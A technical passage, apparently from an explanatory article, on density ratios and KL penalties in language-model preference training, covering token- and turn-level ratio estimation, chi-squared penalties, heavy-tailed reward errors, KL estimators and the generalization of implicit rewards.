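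The KL divergence can grow faster than the number of steps. For example, in the text made of 1,000 two-way choices, each round could multiply the odds of the first option by 1.5.

| Round | Share of first options | KL from previous policy | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 20.1 nats | 20.1 nats |
| 2 | 69.2% | 18.3 nats | 75.9 nats |
| 3 | 77.1% | 15.5 nats | 155.6 nats |
| 4 | 83.5% | 12.4 nats | 245.4 nats |

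The four steps add up to 66 nats, but the policy ends 245 nats from where it began. The 245 nats are the sum of each step's average log-ratio over texts from the final policy, which contain many more first options than the texts the policy wrote at earlier steps. A penalty measured from the latest reference would make the policy appear to slow down.

Proven bounds on the total divergence also loosen with each step. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) analyses a method that makes many small policy updates. A lemma in the paper bounds the KL divergence from the supervised model, for each state, by r_max × (t − 1)/λ at iteration t, where r_max is a limit on the reward and λ is a regularization coefficient.

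More drift isn't necessarily bad. Gorbatovski and colleagues' policies ended further from the original model than ordinary DPO policies did, and GPT-4 rated their answers higher at equal KL divergence. This comparison covered several values of beta, so a lower beta alone doesn't explain the gain. But it used only one 2.8-billion-parameter model and 150 provocative prompts.

### Splitting the response into tokens

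A developer can also keep both models fixed and split the response. Since a response's probability is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum:

log( p(y)/q(y) ) = Σ log( p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁)/q(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) )

The 20.1 nats of the first round above are a sum over many choices, averaging only 0.02 nats each. The two language models give every term of this sum exactly, so only the target ratio needs estimating. The target ratio also splits into one factor per token. Each factor is the average of exp(reward/beta) over the reference model's continuations after that token, divided by the same average before it.

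Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses start with the same word as response D. D makes up a tenth of those responses, and versions of A make up the rest. At beta 1, the target ratio is 16.2 for the opening word and 9.8 for the rest of D, which multiply to 158. But annotators judge whole responses, so their verdicts don't show how much each word contributed.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, fill the gap with an assumption. They apply the Bradley–Terry model at each position t, as if annotators compared the preferred response's next token with the rejected response's next token. The score of a token is the reward to expect if the reference model writes the rest. With w_t and l_t for the two tokens, each following its own prefix, the model side of the ratio is

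R_t = [ p(l_t) × q(w_t)/( p(w_t) × q(l_t) ) × s_t ]^beta

The factor s_t is needed because the prefixes differ, so their normalizing constants no longer cancel as they do in DPO. One version of the method trains a small extra network to predict these constants. Another scores tokens by their advantage over the average token, which turns s_t into a difference between two KL divergences. The training objective averages a Bregman loss on R_t over positions up to the length of the shorter response.

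The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. BPO uses the same family of Bregman losses on whole responses.

| Model | Before | DPO | BPO | Best earlier token-level method | *TokenRatio*, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55.6 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 61.0 and 60.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 70.4 and 70.5 |

The better version on each model beats BPO, by 2.7 and 4.8 points, which is good evidence that the token-level loss helps, but the evidence that it estimates the right ratio is weaker. The method treats a whole response's chance of winning as the product of its tokens' chances. For two evenly matched responses of two tokens, that product is one quarter each, so their chances of winning add up to one half instead of one. In practice, the loss applies the single label at every position, including positions where the two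 responses have nothing in common.

The token-level objective also has a different optimal policy from DPO's. A word's value depends on what the reference model would write next, rather than what the improved policy would. After D's opening word, the reference model produces D only a tenth of the time, so the expected reward is 0.6. The word's target ratio drops from 16.2 under DPO to 0.85, and D's drops from 158 to 8.3. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that better local decisions don't always make a better response, and call their method a surrogate.

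Splitting the loss also weakens its limit on the gap between log-ratios, because the gradient weight falls more slowly as the gap grows. Suppose two responses have 200 tokens each, and their log-ratios differ by 0.1 nats at every position, or 20 nats in total. At beta 0.1, DPO's weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. A logistic loss at each position, with s_t at 1, would still have a weight of nearly 0.5, and would reach 0.12 only when the total gap was 4,000 nats.

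### Splitting an agent's work into turns

An agent is a language model that works in turns, taking an action and then reading the result. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, write the ratio for a whole task as a product over the agent's actions. The probabilities of the results cancel because the environment produces them in the same way whichever model is acting. They then raise each turn's ratio to a power, which is higher for turns where the reference model's average log-probability per token is low. They reason that a failed attempt usually contains many correct turns, and that the model tends to be unsure at the turns that matter.

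The rest follows DIL, the method that imitates chosen responses, and uses a KLIEP-type Bregman loss. To get a usable formula, Zhao and colleagues assume that the ideal policy gives each chosen action a probability close to 1, which for text would mean that only one wording is acceptable.

The table shows average rewards for Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar tasks, in a household simulation (ALFWorld) and a science laboratory simulation (ScienceWorld).

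| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.6 | 61.8 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 86.6 | 62.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, without turn weights | 89.3 | 63.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, with turn weights | 90.1 | 64.5 |

Most of the improvement over DPO comes from the imitation loss. The turn weights add 0.8 and 0.6 points, but their benefit is uncertain because the standard deviation over five runs was between 0.5 and 1.0 in each setting.

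### Errors add up too

When a log-ratio is estimated as a sum of steps, the errors in the steps also add up. Suppose a policy's log-ratio is off by 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 tokens. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total is off by about 0.3 nats. If they all have the same sign, the total is off by 10 nats, which means the ratio is off by a factor of 22,000. Preference training is likely to produce errors with the same sign. For example, if annotators slightly overrate formal writing, the log-ratio will be slightly too high at every formal word.

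Splitting the ratio also can't make up for responses missing from the sample. The target ratio of 16.2 for D's opening word is an average over continuations, and nearly all of it comes from D. If a few hundred responses sampled from the reference model happen to include no D, every response with that opening is a version of A, and the estimate for the word is about 0.47.

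## What does a KL penalty control, and what does it miss?

A developer can't check the policy against the unknown target ratio, but can measure how far the policy has moved from its reference. The KL penalty lowers the training objective as that distance grows. It is the usual safeguard against errors in the reward, because a policy close to the reference is expected to write the kind of responses on which the reward was learned. How well this works depends on what kind of distance the KL divergence, an average log-ratio, measures.

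### An average over the policy's own responses

Each response's contribution to the KL divergence is its policy probability times its log-ratio. Its contribution to the second moment, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence, is its policy probability times the ratio itself. For the four responses and DPO's optimal policy at beta 1, the contributions are as follows.

| Response | Policy probability | Ratio | Contribution to KL | Contribution to second moment |
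|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.235 | 0.39 | −0.22 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.320 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.287 | 2.90 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| D | 0.158 | 158 | 0.80 | 25.0 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.91 | 26.3 |

D dominates both sums, but making D rarer under the reference model increases the second moment far more than the KL divergence. If the reference model produced D once in a billion draws instead of once in a thousand, while the policy still produced it 16% of the time, the KL divergence would rise from 0.91 to about 3.1 nats and the second moment from 26 to about 25 million.

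For any N above e, the share of the policy's output with a ratio of at least N can't exceed KL/(log N − 1). Chen and colleagues prove this inequality for their study of pretraining, but it holds for any two distributions. A second moment of M limits the same share to M/N. The table compares a KL divergence of 1 nat with a second moment of e, which is the stricter condition because it implies a KL divergence of at most 1 nat.

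| Ratio of at least | Largest share of output, KL of 1 nat | Largest share of output, second moment of e |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 2.7% |
| 10⁶ | 7.8% | 0.0003% |
| 10⁹ | 5.1% | 0.0000003% |
| 10⁴³ | 1.0% | practically zero |

A policy can stay within 1 nat of its reference even if one in a hundred of its responses is one the reference would practically never write. A KL penalty limits how often the policy writes such responses, but has little effect on how improbable they are under the reference.

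KL divergence can also improve while coverage gets worse. During training on Chen and colleagues' graph reasoning task, the KL divergence between the data and the model kept falling, but the share of poorly covered answers sometimes rose. For large N, that share predicted best-of-N success better than the KL divergence did.

However, a large ratio isn't always a sign of trouble. In the text made of 1,000 two-way choices, a typical response from the fine-tuned model has a ratio in the hundreds of millions, although no option's probability has changed by more than 20%. The KL divergence, at 0.02 nats per choice, is a fairer measure of such a small, even shift than the second moment.

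### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization of a learned reward. A reward learned from the reference model's responses is accurate on average over those responses. The policy writes different ones, so its average error is a reweighted average. In its simplest form, their argument applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with R for the model ratio:

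average error under the policy = E_q[ R × |error| ] ≤ √E_q[R²] × √E_q[error²]

In the four-response example, a reward with a root mean square error of 0.1 under the reference can have an average error of up to 0.51 under the optimal policy. If the whole error falls on D, D's reward is off by 3.2 and the policy's average error is 0.50, close to the worst case. Unlike the KL divergence, the second moment thus measures how far the reward's accuracy carries over to the policy.

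Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half, add it to the KL divergence, and multiply both by beta. The optimal policy for this mixed penalty satisfies

beta × ( R + log R ) = r(y) − constant

whereas the KL penalty alone gives beta × log R = r(y) − constant. For large ratios the extra R takes over, so the ratio grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the ratio stays below about 1 + B/beta, compared with exp(B/beta) under the KL penalty. With B at 6 and beta at 0.1, those limits are 61 and 10²⁶.

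Whether the stricter limit helps depends on whether D's high reward is accurate. In the next table, D's training reward is 6 and beta is 1, while D's true value is either 6 or −6.

| | Reference | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of D | 0.001 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Average true reward if D is worth 6 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 0.76 |
| Average true reward if D is worth −6 | 0.49 | −0.06 | 0.70 |

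The mixed penalty gives up most of the gain when D is excellent but prevents a loss when D is terrible. Developers often can't tell which case applies from a small dataset sampled from the reference.

To put the mixed penalty into preference training, Huang and colleagues replace log R with R + log R in the DPO loss and clip the resulting difference between the two responses. They call the method χPO. Their main theorem compares its policy with any other policy a developer might want to match. With a suitable beta and n preference pairs, the shortfall in average reward is at most proportional to

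V × exp(2B) × √( C × log(number of candidate policies / δ) / n )

with probability 1 − δ. C is the second moment of the ratio between the policy to be matched and the reference, and V limits the differences in implicit reward. For DPO, earlier analyses instead have the largest such C over all policies that training might choose. χPO can therefore compete with a well-covered policy even when the data say little about the others.

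The theorem assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model generates both responses in each pair, and that the network can represent the optimal policy for the mixed penalty. It does not give a practical sample size. When B is 6, exp(2B) is about 160,000, and offsetting that factor would take 26 billion times as many pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley–Terry model and find it in all comparable earlier work.

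They illustrate the difference with a safe response of reward ½, which the reference produces half the time, and two rare responses, which it produces with probability 1/(2n) each. One rare response has reward 1. The other has reward 0, as do all remaining responses. A dataset of n pairs often contains neither rare response, so the learner may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. If it does and beta is at most 1/(2 log n), the KL-penalized policy produces that zero-reward response at least as often as the safe one.

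A larger beta mostly fixes this case, though. With n = 100 and beta at 0.22, the KL-penalized policy gives the safe response 83% of the time, compared with 93% for the mixed penalty at beta 0.1. With beta set to 1/log n, the KL penalty's shortfall also shrinks like 1/√n. The claim that no beta makes the KL penalty work depends on a more complicated construction.

In tests on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, χPO was much less sensitive to bad settings. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4o.

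| Beta | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best scores of χPO and DPO differ by less than the sampling error. The same beta also gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, and no test used a beta above 0.05, so the tests don't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

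Like the cap of 1/alpha in relative density ratio optimization, the chi-squared limit applies to the whole response, so it restricts a slight change of tone throughout a long answer as tightly as a single bizarre sentence. With rewards between 0 and 1 and beta at 0.05, the limit on the ratio is about 21, or 3 nats. Spread over 200 tokens, that makes each token only 1.5% more likely. The KL penalty would allow 20 nats, or about 10% per token.

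### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can fail when the reward has no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward level and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a smaller divergence from the reference model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

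The proof raises the probability that the reward exceeds t to c/t, then lets t grow. For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1, and let c be 10.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding it | Policy probability | Gain in average reward | KL in nats | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

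The second policy gains as much reward as the first with one five-hundredth of the KL divergence. Nearly all of its responses are ordinary, so if the extreme rewards are errors, it is no more useful than the reference. With such a reward, the sum Z is infinite for every beta, so the penalized objective has no optimal policy and the target ratio doesn't exist.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. For example, if rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.55. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the reward is true quality plus an independent error, both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as beta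 goes to zero.

A chi-squared penalty would stop both policies in the table. By the same inequality, the average reward can change by no more than the reward's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This bound requires the standard deviation to be finite. If the probability of the reward exceeding t were 1/t^1.5, the same construction would drive the chi-squared divergence to zero too.

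To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous case, the larger model on random tokens, was consistent with a light tail. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so a stronger search might find more extreme rewards.

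The theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training. A bounded reward rules out the problem, though this is a drawback when the true stakes are unbounded, as in stock trading.

Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward has a large random error for middling responses but none for the rest. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for them can't raise average quality above about 1. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimization even though open reward models seem to be light-tailed.

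### Offline training and the policy's own responses

The KL penalty is an average over responses sampled from the policy, but DPO trains on responses from another source. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., NeurIPS 2024) shows how much this matters by comparing DPO with reinforcement learning that samples new responses from the policy and measures the penalty on them.

In their counterexample, the reference never produces one of three responses, and DPO learns implicit rewards for the other two that are slightly too low. At beta 0.1, an error of 0.01 in each reward multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1), or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% can go to the third response. The KL divergence and the penalty are then infinite. A real reference model gives every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰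 and received the full 9.5%, it would add about 13 nats to the divergence.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means a limit on the ratio between every possible policy and the reference. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. They acknowledge that the limit can still be huge, because a response with policy probability p can have a ratio of about exp(KL/p). Reinforcement learning on fresh samples controls the KL divergence, but its guarantee is useful only if policies within that divergence have moderate ratios. Huang and colleagues object to the KL penalty because it does not ensure that they do.

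Song and colleagues' practical remedy is to keep the DPO loss on the fixed data and add a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples. They report better summaries and lower divergence than with DPO. Their method is abbreviated HyPO, as is the later method that sets negative reference margins to zero.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to reweight the old samples. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) expands the DPO loss around the point where the two responses in a pair have equal log-ratios. The second-order term is a squared penalty on the difference between those log-ratios. If both responses were sampled from the policy, the gradient of this term would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. When they are sampled from the reference instead, this holds only while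 the two models are close. The paper's method, IS-DPO, therefore multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, R(w) × R(l), which is the product of the two responses' model ratios.

The product of two whole-response ratios varies even more than a single ratio, so Nguyen and colleagues cap it. A cap of e (about 2.7) worked best in their tests. A cap this low removes most of the correction for responses like D. In the four-response example, pairs that include D get 29% of the total weight without the cap, which is their share under the optimal policy, and 0.9% with it.

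The weights also shrink as training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and this effect may matter more. If each of 200 tokens in both responses becomes 1% less likely, the weight falls to 0.018 and the pair almost stops affecting the policy. Nguyen and colleagues call this implicit early stopping. They regard the bias from missing responses as an advantage, because the policy gets no updates where the data have no labels. This suggests that the method works by halting training, and only partly by restoring the KL penalty.

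The results with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model are encouraging but mixed. With GPT-4 as the judge, IS-DPO's answers beat the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time on Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO scored 6.9%, IS-DPO 6.3% and DPO 5.8%. In summarization with beta at 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that didn't overoptimize.

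### Three estimators of the KL divergence

Reinforcement learning programs estimate the penalty from the responses that the policy has just written, usually one token at a time. Three formulas are common, all described in a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. With R for the policy's probability of a token divided by the reference's, they are

K1 = log R

K2 = ½ × (log R)²

K3 = 1/R − 1 + log R

K1 is the plain log-ratio, which is unbiased but noisy. K3 adds 1/R − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples and tends to cancel the noise. K2 and K3 are never negative, but K2 is biased. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of each estimator for a two-way choice, where one option has a probability of 60% under the policy and 50% under the reference, and for the four responses, treating each as one token.

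| Estimator | One choice, true value 0.0201 | Four responses, true value 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.0201 ± 0.199 | 0.91 ± 1.94 |
| K2 | 0.0199 ± 0.004 | 2.29 ± 4.57 |
| K3 | 0.0201 ± 0.005 | 0.91 ± 1.39 |

When the fine-tuned model is close to the reference model, K3 is 36 times less noisy than K1, and K2's bias is only 1%. Once one response has a large density ratio, K3 loses most of its advantage and K2 is off by a factor of 2.5.

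Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator that gives a good value may not give a good gradient. The true gradient is the average of log R × ∇log p over the policy's samples. Two of the three estimators give a different gradient when a program differentiates them directly. The next table uses the example of a token that is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference.

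| Estimator | Value at R = 0.0001 | Factor on ∇log p | Average gradient for a single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −9.2 | 1 | zero |
| K2 | 42 | −9.2 | that of KL(p ‖ q) |
| K3 | 9,990 | −9,999 | that of KL(q ‖ p) |

A negative factor means that training makes the token more likely. K2 has the correct gradient, although its value is biased. K3 has an accurate value, but its gradient grows in proportion to 1/R, so one token with a very small R can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

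Applying K3 to whole responses makes this worse, because 1/R is then a product over tokens. For the 1,000-choice text, K3 computed on the whole response has a standard deviation of about 700 million nats, compared with 0.17 for the sum of K3 over individual choices. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) scores whole responses because its language models don't generate text strictly from left to right, so it uses K2 to avoid K3's exponential term. K2 would average about 222 nats instead of 20 for the 1,000-choice text. That is too inaccurate to use as a measurement, but the error doesn't harm the gradient.

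### Reward or loss

A program can also subtract the estimate from the reward without differentiating it. PPO does this for each token. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, instead puts K3 in the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes K3 as an unbiased estimator, which is true of its value but not of the gradient that GRPO uses.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using beta values from 0.05 to 1 and responses newly sampled from the current policy.

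| Estimator and place | Gradient of KL(p ‖ q) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. Putting K3 in the reward also fails, because for a one-token response its average gradient is the gradient of the difference KL(p ‖ q) − KL(q ‖ p). Near the reference, the two divergences are almost equal, so the penalty nearly disappears. Further away, training may raise KL(q ‖ p) by giving little probability to tokens that the reference favours.

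K3 in the loss keeps the policy close to the reference by penalizing KL(q ‖ p) at each token, but the objective uses a different penalty. K1 in the reward, the correct version, did better. At beta 0.05, it beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Shah and colleagues did not test K2, which has a correct gradient.

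Large training runs add another complication, because the responses often come from a slightly older policy. A token that the older policy sampled readily may have become very unlikely since, and this is when K3's gradient explodes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the resulting noisy updates degrade samples and destabilize training. Its correction multiplies K3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one, and differentiates the whole product. The terms in 1/R cancel, leaving

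(current probability / older probability) × log R × ∇log p

Suppose the reference and the older policy both give a token a probability of 0.01, and the current policy gives it 0.000001. With the weight, the factor on the gradient falls from 9,999 to 0.0009. The weight corrects only for the token, not for the earlier text, which the older policy also wrote. Shah and colleagues note that correcting for the whole sequence would bring back the high variance that comes from multiplying many weights together.

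### Training without a KL penalty

Mathematics and programming often come with a checker that gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. Such a reward has no heavy tail, and an accurate checker leaves the policy few errors to exploit, so the main reasons for a penalty lose much of their force. If the reference model succeeds with probability s, the optimal policy under a KL penalty succeeds with probability

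s × exp(1/beta) / ( s × exp(1/beta) + 1 − s )

| Reference success rate | Beta 1 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% | nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

With beta at 1, the penalty limits accuracy even on easy problems. At small values, it hardly affects accuracy and mainly affects which correct answers the policy gives, because it preserves their relative probabilities under the reference model. Without a penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct solution earns the same reward as one that produces many different correct solutions, so there is no unique target ratio.

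*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports, without giving figures, that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. Shah and colleagues found that performance rose as beta fell from 1 to 0.05 in their tests with fresh samples, as the formula would suggest. Since a small beta barely changes the optimal success rate, any further gain from removing the penalty must come mostly from easier training, for example because the gradient is less noisy.

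The evidence for keeping the KL penalty comes from training on older samples. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles, using responses from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty coefficient (beta) of only 0.005 stabilized it, whether the penalty was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on competition mathematics. They add that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

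This instability may have little to do with distance from the reference. It arises when the current policy differs from the policy that generated the samples, and a KL penalty also keeps these two policies close because it slows all movement. *DeepSeek-V3.2* drops responses with below-average rewards when the current policy has moved too far from the one that sampled them, and reports better stability in some runs. Comparing this filter with a KL penalty, at equal sample age, would show whether the reference model is needed for stability.

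For open-ended tasks, DeepSeek's reward comes from a language model that grades answers against written criteria, so the arguments about reward errors apply again. When summarization runs used an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, they overoptimized their learned reward at a learning rate that was safe with the penalty. A developer with an exact checker and fresh samples can reasonably include zero among the values of beta they try. The case for a penalty is much stronger with a learned reward, and even if the average log-ratio is low, the developer still needs to check the largest log-ratios among the policy's own responses.

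## Can the log-ratio be trusted as a reward on responses the reference rarely produces?

The largest log-ratios usually belong to responses that the reference model rarely produces, and these are the hardest to check. Suppose a second reference model gives response D a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 but otherwise matches the first. With the policy fixed, D's log-ratio rises by log 10, or 2.3 nats. At beta 1, this multiplies the predicted odds that annotators prefer D to another response by ten. Yet the KL divergence between the two references is only 0.0014 nats, and telling them apart from their output would take a few thousand responses. A batch of 100 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no D if it comes from the first reference, and a 99% chance if it comes from the second.

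Both models' probabilities for D can be computed exactly, but training data did little to determine them. If the reference model was trained on little text like D, its probability for D depends on how the network generalizes, and a slightly different training run could have given a value ten times smaller. The same applies to the policy if few of its preference pairs included D. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the errors the two models share but leaves the others.

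High scores must also be rare among the reference's own responses. The ratio averages 1 over those responses, so at most one in N can have a ratio of N or more. At beta 1, an implicit reward of 5 or more occurs at most once in 148 samples on average. A developer who tests the reward on reference samples therefore mostly tests low scores.

How much the log-ratio's reliability on rare responses matters depends on how the developer uses it. Ranking existing responses requires only that better ones score higher. Scaling up the log-ratio to push a policy beyond the fine-tuned model also requires the size of the score to be right. Training a policy to maximize the log-ratio means applying it to whatever text that policy learns to write.

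### Ranking existing responses

Researchers usually measure a reward's accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. The main alternative to the implicit reward is an explicit reward model, which is the same kind of language model with an added output layer that turns its internal representation of a response into a single number. Developers can train the implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

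Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each experiment, they trained both on one of three preference datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

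To find out which kind of change mattered, they varied the prompts and the responses separately. In one test, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the prompts but used responses from a different model. The implicit reward did worse in both.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more complicated pattern with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracies.

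| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

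The implicit reward did worst, relative to the explicit one, when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. When models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, the implicit reward did ten points better than the explicit one, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. On familiar chat data, Lin and colleagues found a tie, while Razin and colleagues found a ten-point gap. This may be because Lin and colleagues used different learning rates and training lengths for the two kinds of reward.

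Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. In the simplest case, each response is one token long and training adjusts only the vectors that represent tokens. The difference in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected token depends only on those two tokens' vectors, so training on the pair leaves all other token vectors unchanged. Any two tokens absent from the training pairs therefore keep equal log-ratios, and the implicit reward can't rank them. In an explicit reward model, training adjusts a single vector that scores every response, so the model can rank an unseen token correctly if the network represents that token much like a familiar one.

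In real training, the effect can be worse than a tie. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer a few sentences of agreement over a few of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit reward ranked every pair of paraphrases correctly. The implicit reward ranked about 2% correctly, so it systematically preferred the wrong answer. Raising the probability of one way of agreeing had lowered the score of other ways.

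They also trained implicit rewards without a reference model to test whether the reference causes the problem, but this did not explain the gap. In these tests at least, errors in the reference's log-probabilities don't seem to be why the implicit reward is less accurate.

### Rare or merely unfamiliar

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can recognize correct answers even when the policy is very unlikely to generate them. This counters a common explanation for the implicit reward's weakness, which is that the model must also generate good responses, often a harder task than recognizing them. To rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ, the policy need not raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/beta), which is about 22,000 for a margin of 1 and a beta of 0.1. If the reference model gives correct answers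 a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, the policy can rank them perfectly while giving them only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles shows the same thing. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a graph that visits every point exactly once, and it is hard to find but easy to check. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. The model that supplied the implicit reward generated no valid routes itself.

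So the log-ratio can be an excellent score for responses that neither model would ever write. The training pairs in this experiment contained many routes of the same kind, which seems to matter more than the probability of any one route. Both studies sort their tests by how the data differ from the training pairs rather than by the responses' reference probability, so they can't show how accuracy depends on rarity alone.

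The log-ratio can also be wrong on responses the reference produces often. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, the reference model produces F, G and H equally often, and the policy is trained mostly on comparisons between F and H. The policy's log-ratio, used as a reward with beta set to 1, predicts that annotators will choose F over G 88% of the time, but they actually choose G 73% of the time.

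### Scoring steps and spotting unfamiliar text

Some methods successfully use the log-ratio to score parts of a response. A process reward rates each step of a solution, which normally requires people or programs to label the steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) instead trains a log-ratio on whether whole solutions are correct, then gets the step rewards from it without further training.

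This works because the model ratio splits over tokens the same way the target ratio does. The log-ratio up to a step is the log of the average full-response ratio when the reference model writes the rest, so a step gets a positive reward if it raises that average. In the earlier example where D shares its opening word with versions of A, that word accounts for 2.8 of D's 5.06 nats.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, these step rewards outperformed the baselines and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the resources needed for development. Adding real step labels to the training data brought no further improvement. The training problems had to be relevant to the test problems, which is consistent with the ranking studies. The step rewards also inherit any error in the score for whole responses, so if the log-ratio overrates D, it also overrates D's opening word.

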